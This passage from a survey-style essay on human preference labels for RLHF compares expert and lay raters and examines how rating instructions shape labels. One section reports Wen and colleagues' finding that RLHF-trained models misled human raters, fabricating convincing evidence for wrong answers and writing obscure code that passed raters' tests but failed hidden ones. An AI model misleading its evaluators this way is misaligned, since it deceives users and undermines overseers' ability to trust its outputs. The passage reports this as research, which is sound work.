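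This reduced the average penalty on the test comparisons by 15%, to 0.578. The penalty for the unweighted model must therefore have been about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every pair even odds. The unweighted model may still have picked winners more often than chance, because overconfidence also raises the penalty. Even so, a reward model trained on ordinary users' votes predicted these labels poorly, and weighting the same votes improved its predictions without new expert labels. The improvement may owe more to subject than to expertise, since the method could have given more weight to votes about mathematics and code. A second test set, called "Expert", doesn't settle this, because the name refers to the difficulty of the prompts and the votes still come from Arena users.

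*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) also changes the subject and the raters together. Its reward models improved when the researchers added labels on counselling answers to the general-purpose HelpSteer2 data, but a model trained on counselling data should judge counselling better whoever labelled it. Two experts checked 200 of the counselling labels; one agreed with 184 and the other with 170.

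Machine translation offers a closer pair of models to compare. Researchers there train models to score translations, much as a reward model scores answers. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes two versions of one such model, COMET. The first was trained on ratings from 0 to 100, which mostly come from non-experts, according to *MetricX-24* (2024). The second was trained on the same kind of rating and then on professional translators' records of specific errors. Because the second version also had two more years of 0 to 100 ratings and a different form of feedback, better performance wouldn't show that the translators' expertise was the cause.

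*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that many reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best labels can improve them further. If so, non-expert labels would add little to those models. But the paper bases this on earlier studies and doesn't run its own experiment comparing expert and non-expert labels.

Researchers could run much of the missing experiment with MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues have already trained reward models on it, and they improved the score on a standard test by three points by using agreement among the four raters as a sign of how strong a preference was. However, their main experiments pool the experts' labels with the crowdworkers'. Researchers could instead train one model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', with the same starting language model and the same pairs. Two more models, each trained on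 the labels of one expert and one crowdworker per pair, would show how much two reward models differ merely because different individuals did the rating.

Similar experiments exist for demographic differences between raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on balanced sets of ratings from different demographic groups, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares training on a representative panel's labels with training on everyone's. The same designs would work for differences in expertise.

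The choice of test would matter too. If each model had to predict its own pool's labels, the model trained on the more predictable pool would score higher, whether or not that pool's labels were accurate. The comparison needs an answer key that neither pool wrote, such as a list of planted errors, and should score accuracy separately from style. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models on summary comparisons with different levels of agreement between raters. The model trained on the comparisons with the most agreement matched experts' ratings of factual consistency best, with a rank correlation of 0.75. On relevance it reached only 0.51, compared with 0.74 for the model trained on a spread of agreement levels. The mixed-agreement model was better at predicting new preference labels, so a test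 that measured only those predictions would have ranked it higher, even though it matched experts less closely on factual consistency.

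## Where experts and lay raters disagree, which of them is right

When experts and lay raters choose different outputs, finding out which group is right requires comparing their labels with a check that neither group supplied. Anyone can check computer code by running it. For translations, the usual check is the opinion of other translators, and for a short story there may be no check at all.

### Wrong answers that convince

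Skilled people can miss errors that a computer would catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted wrong outputs from language models before and after RLHF. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. The correct answers about the passages came from three to five readers who had no time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

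For the passages, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programs, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew the programming language well. Raters had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could also run the programs on their own test cases.

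The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
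|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, the outputs were barely more correct, but raters' approval of them rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, raters were now wrong more than half the time. Raters made no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes per question both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF.

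After training, the passage model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so raters had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet raters could easily find its error.

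Wen and colleagues did not compare more skilled raters with less skilled ones, so their results can't show that lay raters are easier to mislead. Lack of time probably explains many of the mistakes. The passages averaged very roughly 3,800 words (about 5,000 tokens), which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read. Even an expert could not read that much properly in three minutes. A more experienced programmer might have written harder tests, but nobody tried this.

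Giving the people who supply the training labels more time might not solve the problem. The labels used for the first row came from people who worked without a time limit, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose about as much as it did with the Arena votes. Both language models were small by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

### Translators and other bilingual raters

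Translation allows a more direct comparison, because several studies gave the same translations to people with different training. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, one group of professionals marked individual errors, but another rated the translations on the same scale as the crowdworkers, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). These are some of the average ratings for translations from English into German.

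| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| First human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowdworkers saw little difference between the best and worst translations, while the professionals saw a large one. The two groups also disagreed about the paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. The researchers think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to compare with the original. In translations from Chinese into English, the professionals put the two human versions first, while the crowdworkers put them second and seventh out of ten.

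Whether a person or a machine wrote a translation doesn't depend on either group's judgement, so it provides some independent check. The check is imperfect because human translations aren't always better and professionals may favour the habits of their trade. The errors that the professionals marked are stronger evidence. They gave most major errors five penalty points. Major errors added an average of 0.94 points per segment, usually a sentence or a short passage, to the best machine translation into German, and at most 0.28 to the two ordinary human translations. A sceptical developer can ask someone else to check a marked error, which is much harder to do with a score out of six.

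Machine translation has improved greatly since 2021, and the remaining errors are harder to find. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of raters on translations from English into Russian by seven leading systems and one human translator. The first group had worked for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition between systems. The second were in-house raters at the technology company Yandex, who were native Russian speakers with certified advanced English but weren't required to have any training in translation. The third were 13 professional translators, who followed a more detailed procedure.

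| | WMT raters | In-house raters | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The in-house raters marked five times as many errors as the WMT raters, though they followed almost the same procedure, with some added examples of errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the procedure. However, the in-house raters took more than four times as long, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from skill rather than patience.

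The in-house raters marked almost as many major errors as the professionals did, and most of the extra errors the professionals marked were minor. Careful people who know both languages may therefore come close to trained translators on serious errors.

Similar totals don't prove that the two groups marked the same errors. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 English texts, each with two Russian translations. Three professionals marked the errors in every translation. The researchers used two of the professionals' marks as separate references, and compared the marks of the third professional and the other groups with each reference. Native Russian speakers without translation training did the task twice, once with the translations side by side and once with each on its own.

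| Raters | Reference errors found | Serious reference errors found | Own marks that matched the reference | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third professional | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Untrained, side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 68.0% |
| Untrained, one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| WMT raters | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% | 42.7% |

The third professional chose the translation that the reference favoured more often than the untrained raters did, but the difference of 7.3 percentage points is only about 22 of the 300 pairs. The difference may reflect shared habits as well as knowledge, because the reference came from other professionals who had used the same procedure. The professional's lead in finding serious errors is more convincing, because identifying them depends less on taste in Russian prose.

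The WMT raters missed most errors, but a larger share of their marks matched the reference than any other group's. They seem to have had a strict threshold for calling something an error, or to have looked only long enough to find the obvious ones. They probably often marked no error in either translation, which leaves no winner, so their 42.7% in the last column doesn't necessarily mean that they judged worse than chance.

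The researchers also showed GPT-5.2 examples of marked errors before it judged translations, then scored how well its marks matched the reference, with 100 for a perfect match. Without examples it scored 39.3. Examples from WMT raters lowered the average to 37.0, and examples from single professionals left it about the same, at 38.8. Only examples that several professionals had agreed on after discussion consistently improved the score. This is some evidence that careful expert labels are more useful for teaching a model, although the WMT examples differed in procedure as well as in who made them.

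Using a language model to decide between the two groups would tend to favour the lay raters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a study by Bavaresco and colleagues of 11 models on 20 language tasks, in which the models' answers correlated more with non-experts' answers than with experts'. Jha's judges also tended to agree more with non-experts.

### How often experts disagree

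Expert labels would be a poor standard for judging lay raters if experts often contradicted each other. In Popov and colleagues' follow-up, a professional found fewer than half of the errors that a colleague had marked, and about two thirds of the serious ones. Two professionals agreed on the better translation in about 75% of pairs. If every pair has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate must be at least 12%. It could be much higher, because both can be wrong when they agree.

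Professionals in an earlier study weren't much more consistent. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement among those who marked errors for *Experts, Errors, and Context* was 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. Simpler rating methods produced even lower agreement.

Some of this disagreement was about how strict to be. The six professionals who marked errors in German each judged a similar mix of translations, but the harshest gave 45% more penalty points than the most lenient. For Chinese to English, the difference was 79%. Raters also differed in what they counted as an error. One of the German raters hardly ever marked a phrase as awkward, while another often did.

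The result can depend on how researchers combine the experts' labels. When Popov and colleagues averaged the professionals' scores for accuracy and fluency, the human translation narrowly came first. When they added up the errors the same professionals had marked, the human translation came third, behind two machine translations. With the WMT raters' labels, it came third by score and first by errors.

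In Szymanski and colleagues' study, dietitians agreed with other dietitians, and psychologists with other psychologists, about as often as these translators agreed with each other. One expert's label is therefore weak evidence that a medical answer is correct, though it may still be better evidence than one lay rater's label.

### Trained and general readers

Fiction has no answer key of this kind. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers and three language models to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were taking or had completed a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree in creative writing. The writers and models received the same instructions, which included a description of the content and 20 samples of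 the author's work.

The same 28 writers, along with 516 general readers with college degrees, then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without being told which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Both groups chose the better-written excerpt in some comparisons. In others, they saw the original author's text and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. They made 10,920 judgments in total.

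The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which look more extreme than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human text are (1 − p) / p. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference. Trained readers had an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, which the researchers describe as about an eightfold preference for human writing, but these readers still chose the AI text about 27% of the time. The next table gives the odds ratios and shares. The shares for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios and are approximate because they combine three models.

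| AI text and question | Trained readers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Prompted, quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

For the fine-tuned texts, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. Experts and lay raters both preferred the resulting AI text. The gap between the two groups narrowed from about 30 percentage points to 12 on quality and from about 22 to 6 on style. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant.

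Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared the same trained readers with 131 general readers and found that the gap on quality shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7 and was no longer significant. This doesn't show that the gap had closed, because they counted only the majority verdict on each pair, and with 90 pairs a gap must be about 14 points to be clearly more than chance. The larger study had about 20 general readers per pair and could detect smaller differences.

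### The cues that trained readers used

Before fine-tuning, the trained readers may have been reacting to signs of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher Pangram's confidence that a prompted excerpt was machine-written, the less often trained readers chose it. General readers were far less sensitive to the signs Pangram detected.

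Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated how much of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices particular features of style could explain. The number of clichés explained 16.4% of it, and three features together explained 25.4%. After fine-tuning, clichés explained a statistically insignificant 1.3%. Clichés were one cue, but most of what put trained readers off must have been something else, such as features the researchers didn't measure.

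The change after fine-tuning shows that trained readers had no general preference for human authors. They disliked the way prompted models wrote, and when a model stopped writing that way, they chose its work more often than their colleagues' work. Even in their earlier choices, they may have been judging quality and not only detecting machines, since clichés have long been considered a fault in stories, whoever writes them.

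Once the machine habits disappeared, the trained readers' kappa for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, and for style it fell only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54. Given how often they chose each kind of text, two trained readers must have agreed on the better-written excerpt in about 77% of pairs before fine-tuning and 84% afterwards. Their agreement should have collapsed if machine habits had been their only shared cue, so they seem to have shared other standards too. Some of the increase could be luck, because there were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, each of which appeared in three pairs.

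### Quality or shared taste

One explanation is that trained readers notice quality that others miss, and the reasons both groups wrote give this some support. General readers mostly praised texts that flowed well or were easy to follow, while trained readers discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm, and more often quoted the lines they meant. Two trained readers independently criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. One general reader complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, but Wallace was famous for them, so they don't make the imitation inaccurate.

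The other explanation is that the trained readers share a taste. They were 25 to 35 years old, came from similar writing programmes, and had written the human texts in the study. Teachers and classmates in these programmes may have taught them to like the same things. This could make them agree whether or not there is a fact about which text is better.

The writers' reactions on learning which texts were AI-generated complicate both explanations. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them. Some no longer trusted their own judgment of good writing, and one worried that she had chosen what was easy to read over what was original. If she was right, trained readers also use ease of reading, the criterion that general readers give. But someone who has just learned that she preferred a machine's writing to a colleague's has a motive to find fault with her earlier choice.

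General readers' low agreement doesn't settle the matter in the experts' favour. For prompted texts, their kappa was only 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality, but this doesn't mean that they were guessing. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use for test scores, estimates how reliable an average becomes as more people contribute to it. If kappa is a fair measure of one reader's reliability, the average of 19 general readers on quality has a reliability of

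(19 × 0.08) / (1 + 18 × 0.08) = 0.62

The same calculation gives 0.68 for three trained readers. The study used 19 general readers and three trained ones for each pair, so the two panels were about equally consistent. General readers appear to share a weak preference, but large individual differences hide it.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to identify what each group values. They combined five datasets, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, then recorded which features the model relied on most. A program sorted the readers into two clusters by these features, using no information about who was an expert.

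Most lay readers fell into one cluster and most experts into the other, with literature students divided between them. Sentence length, complex grammar, varied vocabulary and readability best predicted the lay readers' preferences. They seemed to like elaborate sentences as long as the text stayed easy to read. Variety of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood mattered more for the experts. The stories experts preferred were less cheerful on average, varied more in mood, and moved less predictably from one sentence to the next. How hard the text was for a language model to predict mattered about equally for both groups.

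This fits the idea that the groups apply different criteria, but the experts and the lay readers rated different stories. In one dataset, 68 business students read film synopses by ordinary people and a small language model, and preferred the model's 58% of the time. In another, seven experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by larger models, and preferred the models' only 2% of the time. Business students might have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too. The expert profile also comes mostly from 13 people. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data show associations, not causes, and that the line between expert and non-expert depends on the dataset.

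*Beyond Correctness* (2026) collected expert labels on 1,800 pairs of creative texts after removing texts with obvious errors. Four standard reward models agreed with these labels only 52.7% of the time on average, about as often as chance, but one model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing agreed with 81.8% of the English labels. No model could do this if expert taste were arbitrary from one text to the next, so the labels follow some pattern, which could reflect either quality or taste. The 11 experts trained together for eight hours on a shared rubric, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least two of three agreed. The study had no lay raters for comparison.

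### Tests that could separate the two explanations

Agreement among people from different backgrounds would be better evidence of quality. A researcher could show the same pairs of excerpts to crime editors, poetry teachers and critics from several countries, none of whom wrote any of the texts. If they agreed with the MFA writers as much as the writers agreed with each other, shared training would be unlikely to explain it. If each group agreed mainly among themselves, taste would be the better explanation. Some pairs should contain two human texts, so that raters can't agree just by recognising the machine's writing.

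Planted flaws could show whether trained readers notice more than general readers do. A researcher might add a stale metaphor to a good story, or let the narrator mention something she can't know, and ask both groups to find the flaw. The researcher could then check who found it, but not how much it matters, since some general readers may notice a stale metaphor and enjoy the story just as much.

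General readers could judge the excerpts again after a month, or after reading a trained reader's reasons, to test whether what they missed matters to them. If quality explains the disagreement, many of them should come to share the trained readers' preference once they notice it. But Wen and colleagues found that a fluent argument can also persuade people of something false, so another group should read equally well-written reasons for the opposite choice. The results would favour the quality explanation only if the trained readers' reasons changed more judgements than the opposing reasons did.

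Judgments of style can be checked more directly than judgments of quality. A researcher could mix unpublished pages by one of the authors with imitations and ask both groups to pick out the real ones. Each choice would be right or wrong. If trained readers did better, their labels on style would deserve more weight, but they might still be no better at judging which excerpt other people should want to read.

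## How ambiguous instructions change labels for model outputs

Trained and general readers may prefer different stories partly because each group has to decide for itself what "better written" means. Raters of ordinary model outputs often have the same difficulty. A short question like "Which response is better?" leaves several decisions to them, which they may make without noticing.

### What laboratories told their raters

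*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. They judged whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and OpenAI explained each word with examples. For instance, a helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble.

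Raters put helpfulness first among these criteria when they labelled training data, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what Ouyang and colleagues "really care about". The researchers hadn't used this order for training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request. Different applications carry different risks, and a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

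A rater who found the graceful paragraph about ice more helpful than the correct sentence would therefore have been right to choose the paragraph for training, but usually wrong to choose it in the final evaluation. Raters in the evaluation were still to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. A question about ice isn't high-stakes, so the choice depends on what the rater counts as "much" and "slightly".

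For borderline cases, the guideline told raters to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, this is a descriptive question inside a prescriptive guideline. A rater who enjoys the paragraph could use the question to justify choosing the paragraph.

Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project. At first they asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Such revisions are sensible, but labels collected before and after a change may measure different things.

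Some errors remained after the revisions. In a separate task on toxic language, raters scored how plausibly an output continued a given text. The published instructions first give a scale from 0 to 2, then define the scores 1, 4 and 7, and then give 2 as the score of a plausible output. On the seven-point scale, 2 is close to "not at all plausible". This confusion could have affected when raters ranked outputs by toxicity, which they were to do if all the outputs were plausible. However, the rating screen may have made the right scale obvious.

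All 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Yet any two of the raters who labelled the training data agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77%. People can find an instruction clear and still understand it differently, so asking them whether it was clear isn't enough.

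Anthropic separated the criteria in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The company's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless one in another. Raters didn't have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, so the developers had to balance the two when they combined the labels in training. Crowdworkers could still interpret "helpful" differently, since one may want a complete answer and another a quick one.

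OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) stresses that safety instructions must be specific enough for different raters to reach the same judgement. In its simplified rule for requests that a model should firmly refuse, a short apology with a statement of inability scores 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Raters subtract a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and give a 1 if the response contains the forbidden content. The rule leaves little for raters to interpret except which language counts as judgemental.

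More recent instructions vary widely in detail. NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines ranked four properties in strict order and told raters when to use each level of preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them, gave raters two sentences of instructions. These told raters that the responses differed in their use of memory and to "judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user".

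### Where raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out why raters disagree. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 of these diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then checked the list on 50 more from each. The table gives the share of diverging pairs to which each cause applied. A pair could have several causes.

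| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
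| What the model can do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from reading the outputs, and their agreement with each other about those causes had a kappa of only about 0.59. They also looked only at pairs on which raters disagreed. Raters probably agree on many pairs that differ in length too, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement.

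It is also hard to tell whether raters disagree because their preferences differ or because the instructions are ambiguous. A rater may mark down a long answer because she dislikes long answers, or because she thinks the developer wants short ones. If the instructions had specified which to prefer, the disagreement might have disappeared.

This study did not vary the instructions, so it can't show what effect clearer ones would have had. But the causes in the table match gaps that instructions often leave.

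Instructions are most obviously ambiguous when they leave a key word undefined. If nobody explains "better", raters can fall back on features they notice without effort, such as length and layout. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train several well-known reward models. When only one of the two responses had list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In the memory study, the number of headings and the relative length were the best predictors of which response people preferred, ahead of anything to do with memory.

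These associations don't show that raters choose an answer because it is long or has headings, since such answers may also contain more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to favour it (+0.36). Lists were an exception, as reward models favoured them about as much as people did. So raters don't seem to favour padding or jargon for its own sake. More often, they disagree about length, and a reward model can turn a weak pattern in their labels into a strong preference.

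Raters can also mistake confidence for accuracy, even when the instruction is clear. Wen and colleagues asked raters to judge whether answers were correct, but convincing arguments for wrong answers still misled many of them.

The second gap occurs when instructions list criteria without ranking them. Raters have to weigh the criteria themselves, and one may forgive a factual error that another considers decisive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some disagreements about errors arise this way, while others occur because a rater missed the error. Raters using NVIDIA's strictly ordered guidelines reached a weighted kappa of 0.489, compared with 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 labels, which came from separate scores for overall helpfulness. The ranking may have improved agreement, but the rating format changed as well.

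Raters may also know too little about the user. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asked a model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One response was a self-introduction as a robust and scalable server, and the other was a command line ready for input. The user could have wanted either. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's raters had the same difficulty, because they had to infer what other people meant from the prompt alone. Raters in this position will probably imagine a user much like themselves, so their labels will reflect their own needs, which may differ from those of a database engineer.

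Rating instructions need a specific rule for refusals. In MultiPref, a fifth of the diverging pairs involved a choice between two ways of declining or correcting a request, such as a gentle reply and a blunter one. Without a rule, raters can only go by their own impression of each refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, avoids part of this problem by making refusal the default label. Raters mark a response as compliance if it has substantial content that directly resolves the request, and as a refusal otherwise, even if it is nonsense. This gives them a label for odd outputs, but they still have to decide what counts as "substantial".

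Rules for ties differ too. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark ties and then left the ties out of reward model training, while NVIDIA didn't allow ties in its later dataset. When raters see no real difference between two outputs but can't mark a tie, a small difference in layout can decide their choice.

Finally, instructions can leave a threshold unstated, as the InstructGPT guidelines do with "much" and "slightly" and SORRY-Bench does with "substantial". Raters then decide for themselves how strict to be.

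Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained on every rater's vote favoured one output about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. In theory, split votes should lead these models to score the two outputs about equally. A language model trained on their rewards would learn to satisfy one side of the disagreement.

### When raters disagree with themselves

In the memory study, 87 participants took queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared an answer that used their personal details with one that didn't. Missing context can't explain the disagreements, because everyone judged answers to their own questions. The criterion was also fairly clear, since they only had to choose the answer they would prefer to receive.

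Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first rated it "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had rated it "slightly better" (58.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and with only ten participants, the overall figure is uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way.

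Suppose each person has a lasting preference but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. He will give the same label twice in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases. One label in five will be wrong about his preference, even though nobody knows it better than he does. Alternatively, his labels may differ because his preference changed, either because he was in a different mood or because he no longer needed the answer.

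The study used only one instruction, so it can't show whether vagueness caused the reversals. A rater asked for an overall preference may attend to tone one day and detail another, in which case asking about one property at a time should make the rater more consistent. This won't help much if the rater is distracted or indifferent.

The result is a useful baseline. InstructGPT's raters, who had detailed instructions, agreed with each other 73% of the time, slightly more often than these ten people agreed with themselves. The two groups rated different outputs, so the comparison is rough, but researchers shouldn't attribute every disagreement between two raters to a difference between them or to the instructions.

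### Experiments on context, format and examples

Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment is strong evidence that detailed guidelines can make raters agree more. Experiments on preferences between model outputs have found smaller effects.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of telling raters more about the user. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. The study used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five collections used to evaluate language models. GPT-4o classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking essential information, with some queries in more than one class.

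Language models then wrote follow-up questions and possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes," for the 1,881 queries that needed them, with about nine questions per query. The researchers assigned raters at random to one of three conditions. Some saw only the query and two responses. Others saw the same kind of responses along with the follow-up answers. The rest also saw the follow-up answers, but the models had received them too before responding. For each of three pairs of models, three people judged 100 examples in each condition.

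Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of raters who sided with the majority. When only the raters received the context, agreement rose for all three model pairs (from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71%, and from 71% to 74%), but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models received it too, one of the three increases was significant, from 66% to 75%.

The paper also reports that context can reverse which model wins. The next table shows results for human and LLM judges separately, using only the conditions in which the models had no context. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the first model won, then the percentage that the second won. The rest were ties.

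| Models compared | People, query only | People, with context | LLM judges, query only | LLM judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

Context changed the winner for the LLM judges in all three rows, although the two models in the second row were almost tied without it. It didn't change the winner for human raters in any row. When the models also had context for writing their responses, human raters reversed two of the three results, and GPT-4o beat Gemini by 53% to 33%. But those raters were reading new responses, so the reversal may show that GPT-4o makes better use of context, not that raters had judged the old responses badly.

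Context also reduced the share of reasons based on surface features, such as style or length, that people and LLM judges gave for their choices, by five to seven percentage points. However, before choosing, the people with context also had to complete a checklist of whether each response met each of the user's requirements, which gave them reasons about content to cite. It is therefore unclear whether the context or the checklist caused the drop, and a developer who only added a sentence about the user might see a smaller effect.

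Many developers ask raters to compare two responses because they assume that comparing is easier than scoring. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this assumption in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, with 33 raters from a graduate computer science course. The raters judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one task they scored each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better response and indicated how much better it was. The same people did both tasks at different times, with the items in a new order.

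The researchers left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations, but they held an hour of training with examples that covered helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts.

Comparing responses didn't make raters noticeably more consistent. When Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out a winner from the separate scores, the kappa between two raters was 0.38, compared with 0.40 when the raters chose a winner directly. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for scores of how good each response was and 0.43 for judgments of how much better one response was than the other. The supposed advantage of comparison may depend on a clear criterion, which these raters didn't have.

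In the same experiment, raters made the same choice in both formats for 60% of pairs. Two different raters using the same format agreed on 54% or 59% of pairs, depending on the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the two formats may measure different things. But nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. Participants in the memory study repeated only 68% of their choices when the format stayed the same. At that rate, ordinary inconsistency would account for most of the mismatches between formats.

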